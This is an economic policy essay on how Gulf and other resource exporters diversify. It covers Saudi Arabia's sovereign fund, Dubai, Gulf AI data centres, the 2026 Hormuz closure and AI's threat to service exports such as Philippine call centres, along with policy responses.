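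Exports are a stricter test of diversification than domestic sales, because foreign demand does not depend on Saudi salaries. Chemicals and plastics make up nearly half of non-oil goods exports, but they offer little protection against a fall in the value of oil and gas.

Income from tourism depends less on oil. Saudi Arabia received about 30 million foreign visitors in 2024, many of them pilgrims to Mecca and Medina. Pilgrims were one of the kingdom's main sources of income before it found oil. But many of the other visitors come from neighbouring states, where holiday budgets also depend on oil.

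The rise in private-sector employment among Saudis is one of the plan's clearest achievements. The number of Saudis working for private firms grew from about 1.7 million in 2019 to about 2.4 million in 2024, while the number of Qataris in private firms did not grow between 2018 and 2024. Mandatory hiring quotas for citizens and wage subsidies explain part of the Saudi rise, and it is unclear how many of these jobs would outlast the construction boom. But the new employees have gained private-sector experience that most Gulf citizens lack.

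### The Public Investment Fund

Much of the money for Vision 2030 comes through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund that the crown prince chairs. About four-fifths of its investments are inside Saudi Arabia. They include a new airline, mines, football clubs, hotels on the Red Sea and Neom, a planned city in the north-western desert.

The PIF's assets rose from $150 billion in 2015 to more than $900 billion at the end of 2025, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). Investment returns account for only a small part of this growth. The fund reports an average return of 5.8% a year since 2017, and at that rate $150 billion would grow to only about $264 billion in ten years. The state supplied most of the rest, partly by transferring 16% of Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, to the fund and its subsidiaries between 2022 and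 2024. At market prices, those shares are worth roughly a quarter of the fund's assets, and they would lose value in the shock the fund is supposed to guard against.

Even if all $900 billion were safe, a 3% return would provide $27 billion a year, compared with the roughly $160 billion the Saudi state earned from oil in 2025. The fund's net profit that year was $17 billion, more than double the previous year's but less than 2% of its assets.

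Supporters of the PIF would reply that it is meant to create industries rather than replace rent, and that new industries take years to earn a profit. This is a fair defence, but those industries must then be judged by their export sales. Lucid, an American maker of electric cars that the fund controls, opened a Saudi factory in 2023 to assemble cars from kits. Botswana's Hyundai plant also assembled kits, and the Saudi factory will need local suppliers and foreign customers to do better. The fund also competes with private companies for builders, engineers and bank loans.

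The fund's strategy for 2026–2030 shifts from rapid growth and large injections of capital to "value creation", with more attention to returns, efficiency and private investors, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund* (2026). Lack of money probably explains part of the change. The state's deficit was more than 5% of GDP in 2025, and in 2024 the fund wrote about $8 billion off the value of its giant building projects.

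Judging projects more strictly on their returns should stop some bad ones, which the governments that built steelworks in the 1970s failed to do. But profit alone is a weak test of diversification, and Cherif and Hasanov would ask how much each company sells abroad.

### Dubai's head start

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi has more than 90% of the country's oil. Dubai began exporting oil in 1969, but its output peaked in 1991, and oil now contributes about 1% of its GDP.

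Dubai's rulers built new sources of income while the oil lasted. They opened a huge port at Jebel Ali in 1979. In 1985 they founded the airline Emirates and created a duty-free zone beside the port where foreigners could own companies outright. In 2024 more than 90 million passengers used Dubai's main airport. Measured by output, Dubai is the Gulf's best example of an economy that replaced its oil income before losing it.

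It is less clear that a larger oil exporter could copy Dubai. Dubai's merchants had been trading with the region since the early 1900s, so its ports and airlines extended an existing trade. Its oil reserves were modest and visibly running out, whereas Abu Dhabi had enough for generations and diversified later. There may also be little room for several such hubs, since Saudi Arabia's new airline, its tourist resorts and the offices it wants foreign companies to move to Riyadh all compete directly with Dubai.

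Dubai also earns much of its income from neighbours with oil, by reselling goods to them, managing their money and selling them flats. In 2009, after the world financial crisis, its property prices roughly halved, a state-owned conglomerate asked to delay its debt payments, and Abu Dhabi lent Dubai $10 billion. A lasting fall in the value of oil would reduce both the income of Dubai's customers and Abu Dhabi's ability to lend to it again.

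About nine in ten of Dubai's residents are foreigners. They bring skills the emirate never had to teach. They can leave when business is bad, which saves the government the cost of supporting them but shrinks the economy quickly.

### Who owns the chips and the models

Data centres that train and run AI models are the Gulf's largest new bet. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned mainly by the PIF. It planned to build 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Humain's partners include the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which agreed to use 500 megawatts.

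Abu Dhabi announced a campus of up to 5 gigawatts in the same month. G42, a technology group chaired by the president's brother, is building the first gigawatt for the American company OpenAI, which is to run it with the cloud company Oracle. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's clean-energy company, is building a solar plant with enough batteries to supply a gigawatt day and night.

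The Gulf partners provide land, power, permits and much of the capital. American companies design the chips and own the leading models that will run on them, while a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips. Humain has an Arabic model, ALLaM, and an Abu Dhabi institute publishes the Falcon models, but neither matches the best American ones.

The American government also decides how many advanced chips companies may export. In November 2025 it allowed Humain and G42 each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity requires about half a million, so each permit covered only about 70 megawatts.

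Abu Dhabi has also bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic through MGX, a state-backed company. Like Norway's foreign shares, these holdings diversify assets rather than jobs, but they concentrate risk in one technology.

### A new industry or another way to sell energy

In 2025 Oracle agreed to provide OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity for about $300 billion over some five years, or $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year. The table gives a rough breakdown of where that money goes, using assumed costs for a data centre priced at $50 billion per gigawatt, of which $35 billion is for chips.

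| Per gigawatt, per year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Payment from the customer | 13.3 |
| Wear of the chips, over five years | 7.0 |
| Wear of buildings and other equipment, over 15 years | 1.0 |
| Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.4 |
| Normal return of 8% on the investment | 4.0 |
| Left over as rent | 0.9 |

A Gulf state that sold only electricity to a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus would earn about $2.2 billion a year. At $70 a barrel, the UAE's crude exports of about 2.7 million barrels a day bring in some $69 billion a year, so the electricity sales would replace about 3% of that income.

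If the state also owned the chips, the campus would earn about $67 billion a year, nearly as much as the crude. Most of that would go abroad to pay for the chips, leaving a rent of only about $4.5 billion. Exports would look much more diversified in the trade figures, but the country would keep little of the money. The state would also carry the risk, because a 10% drop in the price customers pay would wipe out the rent.

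So the description of data centres as energy sold in another form is only partly right. Power from solar panels does not depend on the price of oil, and AI companies would still need computing after the world stopped burning petrol, so by that standard the data centres count as diversification. But cheap energy gives the Gulf only a small advantage. If its power cost half as much as a competitor's, it would save about $0.4 billion a year, or 3% of the customer's payment. Its larger advantages are ready capital and fast permits, while developers in America and Europe often wait years for a grid connection, but competitors could catch up.

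Local companies might turn data centres into a broader industry by using them to sell services abroad. That takes engineers and entrepreneurs, whom the Gulf has tried to attract and train through projects such as Education City and KAUST. A data centre needs few permanent staff, and a state that lives on payments from a few foreign tenants would resemble the rentier state it was trying to leave behind.

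### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, setting off what the IEA calls the largest threat to energy security in history (Gulf Times, *Mideast crisis 'largest threat' to energy security ever*, 2026). The war curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Gulf has lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply so far. That equals 140 days of the pre-war flow of 20 million barrels a day.

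The war is not a technological shock, so it is a partly misleading test of diversification, as the pattern of losses shows. The table lists the IMF's October 2026 forecasts, each country's alternative route, and its export concentration in 2010 on Ross's measure.

| | GDP forecast, 2026 | Way to export oil without the strait | Export concentration, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −16.7% | none | high |
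| Iraq | −16.0% | limited, by pipeline to Turkey | high |
| Qatar | −15.6% | none | moderate |
| Bahrain | −11.3% | none | low |
| UAE | −3.9% | pipeline to Fujairah, for part of its exports | moderate |
| Saudi Arabia | −3.3% | pipeline to the Red Sea | high |
| Oman | +4.1% | ports outside the strait | moderate |

Export routes explain these figures much better than diversification. The four countries with little or no alternative route are forecast to lose about 15% on average, and the other three about 1%. Saudi Arabia had some of the most concentrated exports in the world, yet its forecast loss is less than a third of Bahrain's. Sergie (2026), in *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock*, notes that Oman had reformed its economy before the war and suffered relatively little damage. The reforms probably helped Oman's finances, but its open-sea coastline is the simpler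 explanation for its growth.

Diversification may still have made some difference. Bahrain had the most varied exports of the four trapped countries and the smallest loss. But its main non-oil export, aluminium, also leaves mostly by ship through the strait, so having more products did not give it another export route. The UAE has both a pipeline and a varied economy, and GDP figures cannot separate their effects.

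The figures also measure the volume of output rather than income. Oil prices rose during the war, so Saudi Arabia and Oman earned more on each barrel they could ship, and the fall in Saudi output overstates the damage to the government's budget.

The war exposed weaknesses in several of the Gulf's new sectors that oil wells do not share. Tourists and foreign professionals stay away from places under missile attack, and Dubai's container port lies inside the Strait of Hormuz. Data centres can export their services by cable, but in March drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain and interrupted services for their customers. A slow fall in oil demand would not cause these problems, so tourism, aviation and computing might be better replacements for oil in peacetime than they appear to be during the war.

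Savings mattered as much as routes or new sectors. Kuwait and Iraq face nearly the same fall in output, but Kuwait has foreign savings of more than $600,000 per citizen. Iraq has 46 million people and no comparable fund, and it relies on oil for about 90% of its budget revenue. A government with large savings can keep paying salaries through a year like this one, though a technological shock would last far longer.

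### How the war could speed up the fall in demand

Oil sales have begun to recover, as they do after a war. In November the IEA expected world supply to exceed demand by more than 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026, because Middle East exports were recovering faster than demand (EconoTimes, *IEA Forecasts 2026 Oil Surplus Above 1.7 Million Barrels a Day*, 2026). Blum (2026) reported in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* that attacks on ships continued and that the conflict was escalating again by 20 November.

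The lasting danger for exporters is that customers learn to do without them, as Germany did with Chilean nitrate in the First World War and the United States with Malayan rubber in the Second. Birol argues that importers are now responding similarly, choosing to "build energy at home" instead of buying it abroad. In the Additional Response Case, electric vehicles alone replace more than 11 million barrels of oil a day by 2035.

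Headwaters Wire reports that, in the IEA's projections for a long period of danger in the strait, the need for oil shipments through Hormuz falls from 20 million barrels a day before the war to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035. Weaker demand can explain only a small part of that drop, since world consumption in the Additional Response Case is 4.4 million barrels a day below the stated-policies path in 2035. Most of the drop must come from pipelines that bypass the strait and from producers elsewhere, but the IEA expects the Middle East to remain the largest exporter.

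Gulf governments therefore face two dangers, war and a fall in demand for oil, and the same spending rarely protects against both. A pipeline to the open sea would protect Kuwait's exports in another war, but it would lose its value along with the oil if electric vehicles replaced petrol and diesel ones.

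## What the record implies for governments preparing for AI

Gulf governments expect oil demand to fall slowly, if at all. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change exporters' earnings much sooner. It may lower the price of the office work that some countries do for foreign clients and raise the price of the metals and energy that others sell. The history of nitrate, indigo and diamonds is a guide for countries that sell office work. A better guide for exporters of metals and energy is the price booms of the 1970s and 2000s, which left most oil exporters more dependent on oil than before.

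### What AI may make cheaper and dearer

AI is lowering the price of work that people do by phone or computer. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25–50%. In India, clients of IT firms are renegotiating contracts and pushing for lower prices, the rating agency Crisil said in IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). Crisil also blames weak client spending and political uncertainty for the sector's slow growth, so AI explains only part of it. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, thinks AI could shrink the markets for software maintenance, infrastructure services and call centres, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

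AI systems now also write software, draft contracts and do financial analysis, which puts similar pressure on higher-skilled work. A resource exporter that plans to diversify into software, finance or business services would be entering fields where AI is lowering the price of work.

AI data centres compete with other buyers for electricity, memory chips, copper and sites with a grid connection. In the year to May 2025, power stations on PJM, the largest American electricity grid, earned about $29 a day for each megawatt they kept available. The rate for the year that began in June 2026 is $329, partly because of data centres. Contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by more than half in the first quarter of 2026. Copper passed $13,000 a tonne for the first time in January 2026, up from about $9,000 a year earlier.

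Resource exporters gain from only some of these increases. South Korean and American companies make most memory chips, so countries elsewhere pay more for phones and computers. Electricity does not travel far, but exporters of natural gas and uranium can sell the fuel used to generate it.

AI's direct effect on copper demand is smaller than one might infer from the price. By a common estimate, a data centre contains about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Building 10 gigawatts of data centres a year would therefore use about 270,000 tonnes, or about 1% of the world's yearly consumption. New power lines add to that demand, but mine accidents and American stockpiling ahead of possible tariffs also raised the price.

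Matthew Barnett, cited in *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), points out that AI can multiply the supply of labour but not of fixed inputs such as land. Owners of the scarce input could then collect a growing share of income. By the same reasoning, natural resources such as ore and cheap energy might gain value, unless AI also helps engineers find substitutes.

Zambia mines roughly 900,000 tonnes of copper a year, so each $1,000 rise in the price per tonne adds about $900 million to its annual sales. That is eight times the value of all the new types of product it began exporting between 2003 and 2018. This extra income makes new exports look unimportant and, through Dutch disease, makes them harder to produce. Ross and Werker found that African exporters failed to turn the previous boom into new exports. Another invention could also end the current boom, as chip companies are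 already developing optical links to replace some of the copper cabling inside data centres.

### Call centres, an export already under pressure

Call centre services are the closest current example of an export that AI might replace. Worldwide, call centre employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, according to Revelio Labs. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing, so a general economic slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

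The Philippines, one of the largest exporters of such work, seems to contradict this. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, about 8% of GDP. The economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the contact centre segment grew by about 60,000 workers to 1.68 million.

The data may explain part of the contradiction. Revelio Labs bases its counts largely on online professional profiles, which may cover Filipino agents poorly, while the Philippine figures come from industry associations, which have a reason to sound confident. But both sets of figures could be right, because a shrinking industry can still move to cheaper places. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an early AI tool for translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist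 at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that AI may now be making labour easier to trade, as the translation tool did for goods. If so, the Philippines could gain work from richer countries for some years before the industry shrinks enough to reduce employment there, much as Gulf oil wells would be among the last to close.

Employment growth in the industry there has already slowed, from 8.2% in 2023 to about 4% in 2025. In July the industry association cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, so employment could end up below its 2025 level, as Ammachchi (2026) notes in *The Philippine Paradox*. Punongbayan calculates that the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, so the cut partly corrects an unrealistic plan.

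The association says it now wants more valuable work rather than more workers (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026), but its forecasts hardly reflect this. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) puts expected revenue in 2028 at $43.3–50.5 billion. Dividing by the forecast number of workers gives about $23,400 each in the worst case and $23,600 in the best, compared with $21,000 in 2025. The old target of $59 billion from 2.5 million workers also comes to $23,600 each, so the association has lowered its employment forecast without raising its forecast of revenue per worker.

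Official job figures may also miss the first losses. Philippine employers can place workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Former employees of the American company TTEC allege that it placed at least 1,500 people on this status, Ammachchi reports. After introducing AI, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut hundreds of jobs at an offshore contractor with no formal layoff on its own books, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the effects in the United States may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

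A government that waits for unemployment to rise would therefore notice the shock late, as would a Chilean official who watched only nitrate tonnage. New hiring and hourly contract prices are better early signs. Neither would isolate the effect of AI, because American politicians have also proposed measures against moving call centres abroad. Two such bills were still in committee in mid-2026, but Punongbayan thinks the prospect alone could make clients postpone expansion.

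Unlike oil or nitrate income, call centre income goes mostly to wages, so a collapse would hit nearly two million households first and the state's budget second. The workers also cannot easily move into better-paid jobs. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who left call centre work for another job moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

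### How long a replacement takes to grow

Suppose a resource provides 25% of a country's output and another industry provides 5%. To make up for the loss of the resource, that industry has to grow sixfold, from 5% to 30% of the original output. At a yearly growth rate of g, this takes ln(6)/ln(1 + g) years. Manufacturing grew by an average of 2.6% a year in the 42 resource-dependent countries that Lashitew and colleagues studied, and at that rate it takes about 70 years. At Oman's record 10.9%, it takes about 17. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates and for industries that start larger.

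| Yearly growth per head | Years needed if the industry starts at 5% of output | If it starts at 10% | If it starts at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average of the 42 countries) | 70 | 49 | 38 |
| 5.9% (Malaysia) | 31 | 22 | 17 |
| 8.6% (Indonesia) | 22 | 15 | 12 |
| 10.9% (Oman) | 17 | 12 | 9 |

The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that the rest of the economy doesn't grow. If the entire non-resource economy, which makes up 75% of output, grew by 2.6% a year, it would make up the loss in 11 years. But many of those businesses depend on resource money, and few earn foreign currency. Other figures in the table are too optimistic, because an industry that already makes up 15% of output is unlikely to grow as fast as Oman's, which started from almost nothing.

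The time governments have to prepare is very uncertain. Drago and Laine wrote in April 2025 that the heads of leading AI companies expected systems able to outperform people at most valuable work within a few years, some as early as 2026. AI researchers were far more cautious in a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but put full automation of all occupations at 2116. AI has since advanced faster than most researchers expected, so those dates now look too late.

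If the launch of ChatGPT was the first credible warning, exporters would have eight years to prepare for a loss in 2030, less than any lead time in the table. They would have 25 years to prepare for a loss in 2047, enough for an industry that started at 10% of output and grew as fast as Malaysia's. Both calculations assume that a government began preparing at once, and four of those years have already passed.

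Inventions usually take longer to spread than their makers expect, and a fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is modest. But synthetic nitrate spread only as fast as companies could build ammonia factories, whereas a call centre's client can switch to AI over the internet. Past lead times may therefore overstate how long governments have to prepare for AI in services.

### The intelligence curse

Preparing for AI also depends on whether governments will still want to invest in their people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essays that many will not. They expect companies first to stop hiring junior staff and then to automate the jobs above them, until income comes mainly from capital, natural resources and control of AI. States would then live on taxes from AI companies, and schools, roads and fair courts would no longer bring in much extra revenue. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence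 curse, after the resource curse, and think it would be the stronger of the two because AI keeps improving and, unlike an oil field, does not run out.

The argument is rentier theory with a new source of rent, so it can be tested against the record of oil states. In Lashitew and colleagues' data for 1981–2014, Norway and Saudi Arabia had similar output per working person, about $91,000 and $87,000. But Norway spent 1.21% of GDP on research and Saudi Arabia 0.06%, and Saudi university enrolment was a little over half of Norway's. Norway's example shows that large rents don't force a government to neglect its people's skills.

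The wider pattern in the 42 countries partly supports Drago and Laine. University enrolment was lower in countries that depended more on resources, but not in those with more rent per head. The important factor may therefore be how much income a state has from other sources. Norway's fund pays for about a quarter of the state budget, and taxes on an educated workforce pay for much of the rest, so its government still gains from good schools.

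Even pure rentier states differ greatly in how well their people fare. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had rents of about $8,000 per head and a single ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to buy support with public services. Drago and Laine reply that this pressure would weaken if rulers could use AI to watch everyone and drones to suppress uprisings without soldiers.

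Some critics of the theory doubt that the resource curse exists in its usual form, and the mixed evidence on oil and autocracy gives them some support. Others say that an AI able to run a whole economy would be so dangerous that job losses would be a secondary worry. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a published response, agrees with much of the warning but proposes citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, as the remedy.

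A more basic objection is that most resource exporters will have little AI revenue to live on. The main AI companies are in the United States and China, and only those countries and a few investors such as the Gulf states can expect large payments from them. In 2025 Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF estimated that AI's boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. A government in Zambia or Nigeria will more likely keep relying on copper or oil while AI removes some of the office jobs it might have taxed. Its people would face the older resource curse, with less chance of escaping it through office work.

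The theory suggests that countries that will earn AI rents should establish taxes and public oversight while the state still needs its workers, because doing so will be much harder once it no longer needs them. Norway had broad taxes, elections and a capable civil service before it found oil.

### Funds that hold AI shares

A government that expects to lose export income to AI can insure itself by buying shares in the companies likely to gain from it. The shares gain value if AI advances quickly and exports fall, and they lose value if AI disappoints and exports survive. The government also has to save less. If the shares quadrupled in the same event that destroyed an export worth 25% of output, a fund worth 2.1 times yearly output beforehand would be enough, instead of the 8.3 times needed without that gain.

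The insurance suits some exporters much better than others. It would help the Philippines, whose main service export could shrink because of AI. A copper exporter that bought chip makers' shares would lose on both its copper and its shares if companies stopped building data centres, so it would do better with shares in other industries.

Chile's nitrate is an imperfect precedent because BASF's process was hard to copy. If many companies offer similar AI models, competition may pass most of the gains to their customers rather than their shareholders. The Philippines has the best reason to buy the insurance but is among the countries least able to afford it, because it has no resource rent on the scale of Norway's with which to start a fund.

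### Skills when the technology keeps changing

General education has the best record of any option in poorer exporters. Indonesia built primary schools that later proved useful to factories nobody had planned at the time, whereas specialised training left some Kazakh graduates without an employer.

AI makes it even riskier to train people for particular jobs. Drago and Laine cite a finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow about elevenfold during a two-year master's course and more than a hundredfold during a four-year degree. A ministry that chooses subjects today is guessing what machines will be unable to do when the students graduate.

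Punongbayan wants the Philippines to tie publicly funded training to jobs that employers are filling now, and to judge it by whether graduates find work, keep it and earn more. That is a better test than counting certificates. A 2025 study he cites found that AI assistance raised customer support workers' productivity by 15%, with the largest gains for beginners. But when beginners become more productive, firms can manage with fewer of them. A Stanford study of American payrolls found in August that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, largely because of weaker hiring. If firms stop hiring beginners, nobody gains the experience that better jobs require, so Punongbayan also wants paid apprenticeships.

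### New industries that have to sell abroad

Making new firms export early is the industrial policy with the best record. It is even more useful when technology changes quickly, because foreign customers stop buying soon after a cheaper rival appears.

Choosing an industry is harder now than it was for Korea, which could count on low wages to undercut richer countries for decades. Punongbayan suggests that the Philippines specialise in complex customer support, financial analysis and healthcare administration. AI systems are improving quickly at much of this work, so specialising in it may help only temporarily. Drago and Laine think capable robots will arrive later than AI that can do office work, which would give factories, farms and hotels more time before they are automated. But robots may improve faster once AI helps to design them.

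Time is the main obstacle, since even Chile's salmon and Malaysia's electronics industries took about twenty years. A government can support several small projects and close those that have no foreign sales after a few years, which costs far less than building one steelworks. A data centre would easily pass this export test, so its backers should also have to show how much of the income stays in the country.

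### Giving citizens shares of their own

A state could also give its citizens direct claims on capital, so that their income would not depend on jobs or on the government's goodwill. Alaska, the closest precedent, has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 per person. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment.

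Alaska also shows how such a promise can weaken. Since 2016 its politicians have paid less than the traditional formula would give, because they needed the money for public services. Citizens would be more secure if they owned the shares in personal accounts, which a government can raid less easily than a common fund like the one Nigeria's governors emptied.

The sums are small outside the richest exporters. Timor-Leste's fund of about $13,000 per person would pay each person $390 a year at a 3% return, which would help a poor family but not replace a wage. Drago and Laine would go further and spread AI itself, by building tools that make people more productive and giving individuals control over their own AI systems. A mineral exporter can adopt such tools, but it has little say in what the countries and companies that develop AI choose to build.

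### Preparing to adjust afterwards

Because nobody knows which exports AI will damage, a government may do better to prepare to change quickly than to bet on one new industry. Indonesia changed quickly after oil prices fell in the 1980s, with the help of schools and roads it had already built.

Several preparations are useful whatever happens. Low public debt and savings in liquid foreign assets give governments the time that Botswana lacked when its diamond sales collapsed. A currency that can fall helps new exporters, and simple customs rules let them start quickly. Unemployment insurance would matter more for call centres than it did for oil fields, because the losses would affect many more households.

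These measures also protect a country against price cycles, depletion and war, so they are worth having even if AI does little harm. But they may work less well than they did for Indonesia, whose recovery relied on cheap labour to make shoes and clothes. If AI and robots reduce the value of cheap labour everywhere, even a country that adjusts quickly may find that its next product is losing value. A government that relies on adjusting later therefore needs a larger reserve than Indonesia needed. It should also decide in advance what would trigger reform, such as two years of falling new hires or contract prices, because exporters from Chile to Botswana waited for a recovery that did not come or did not last.
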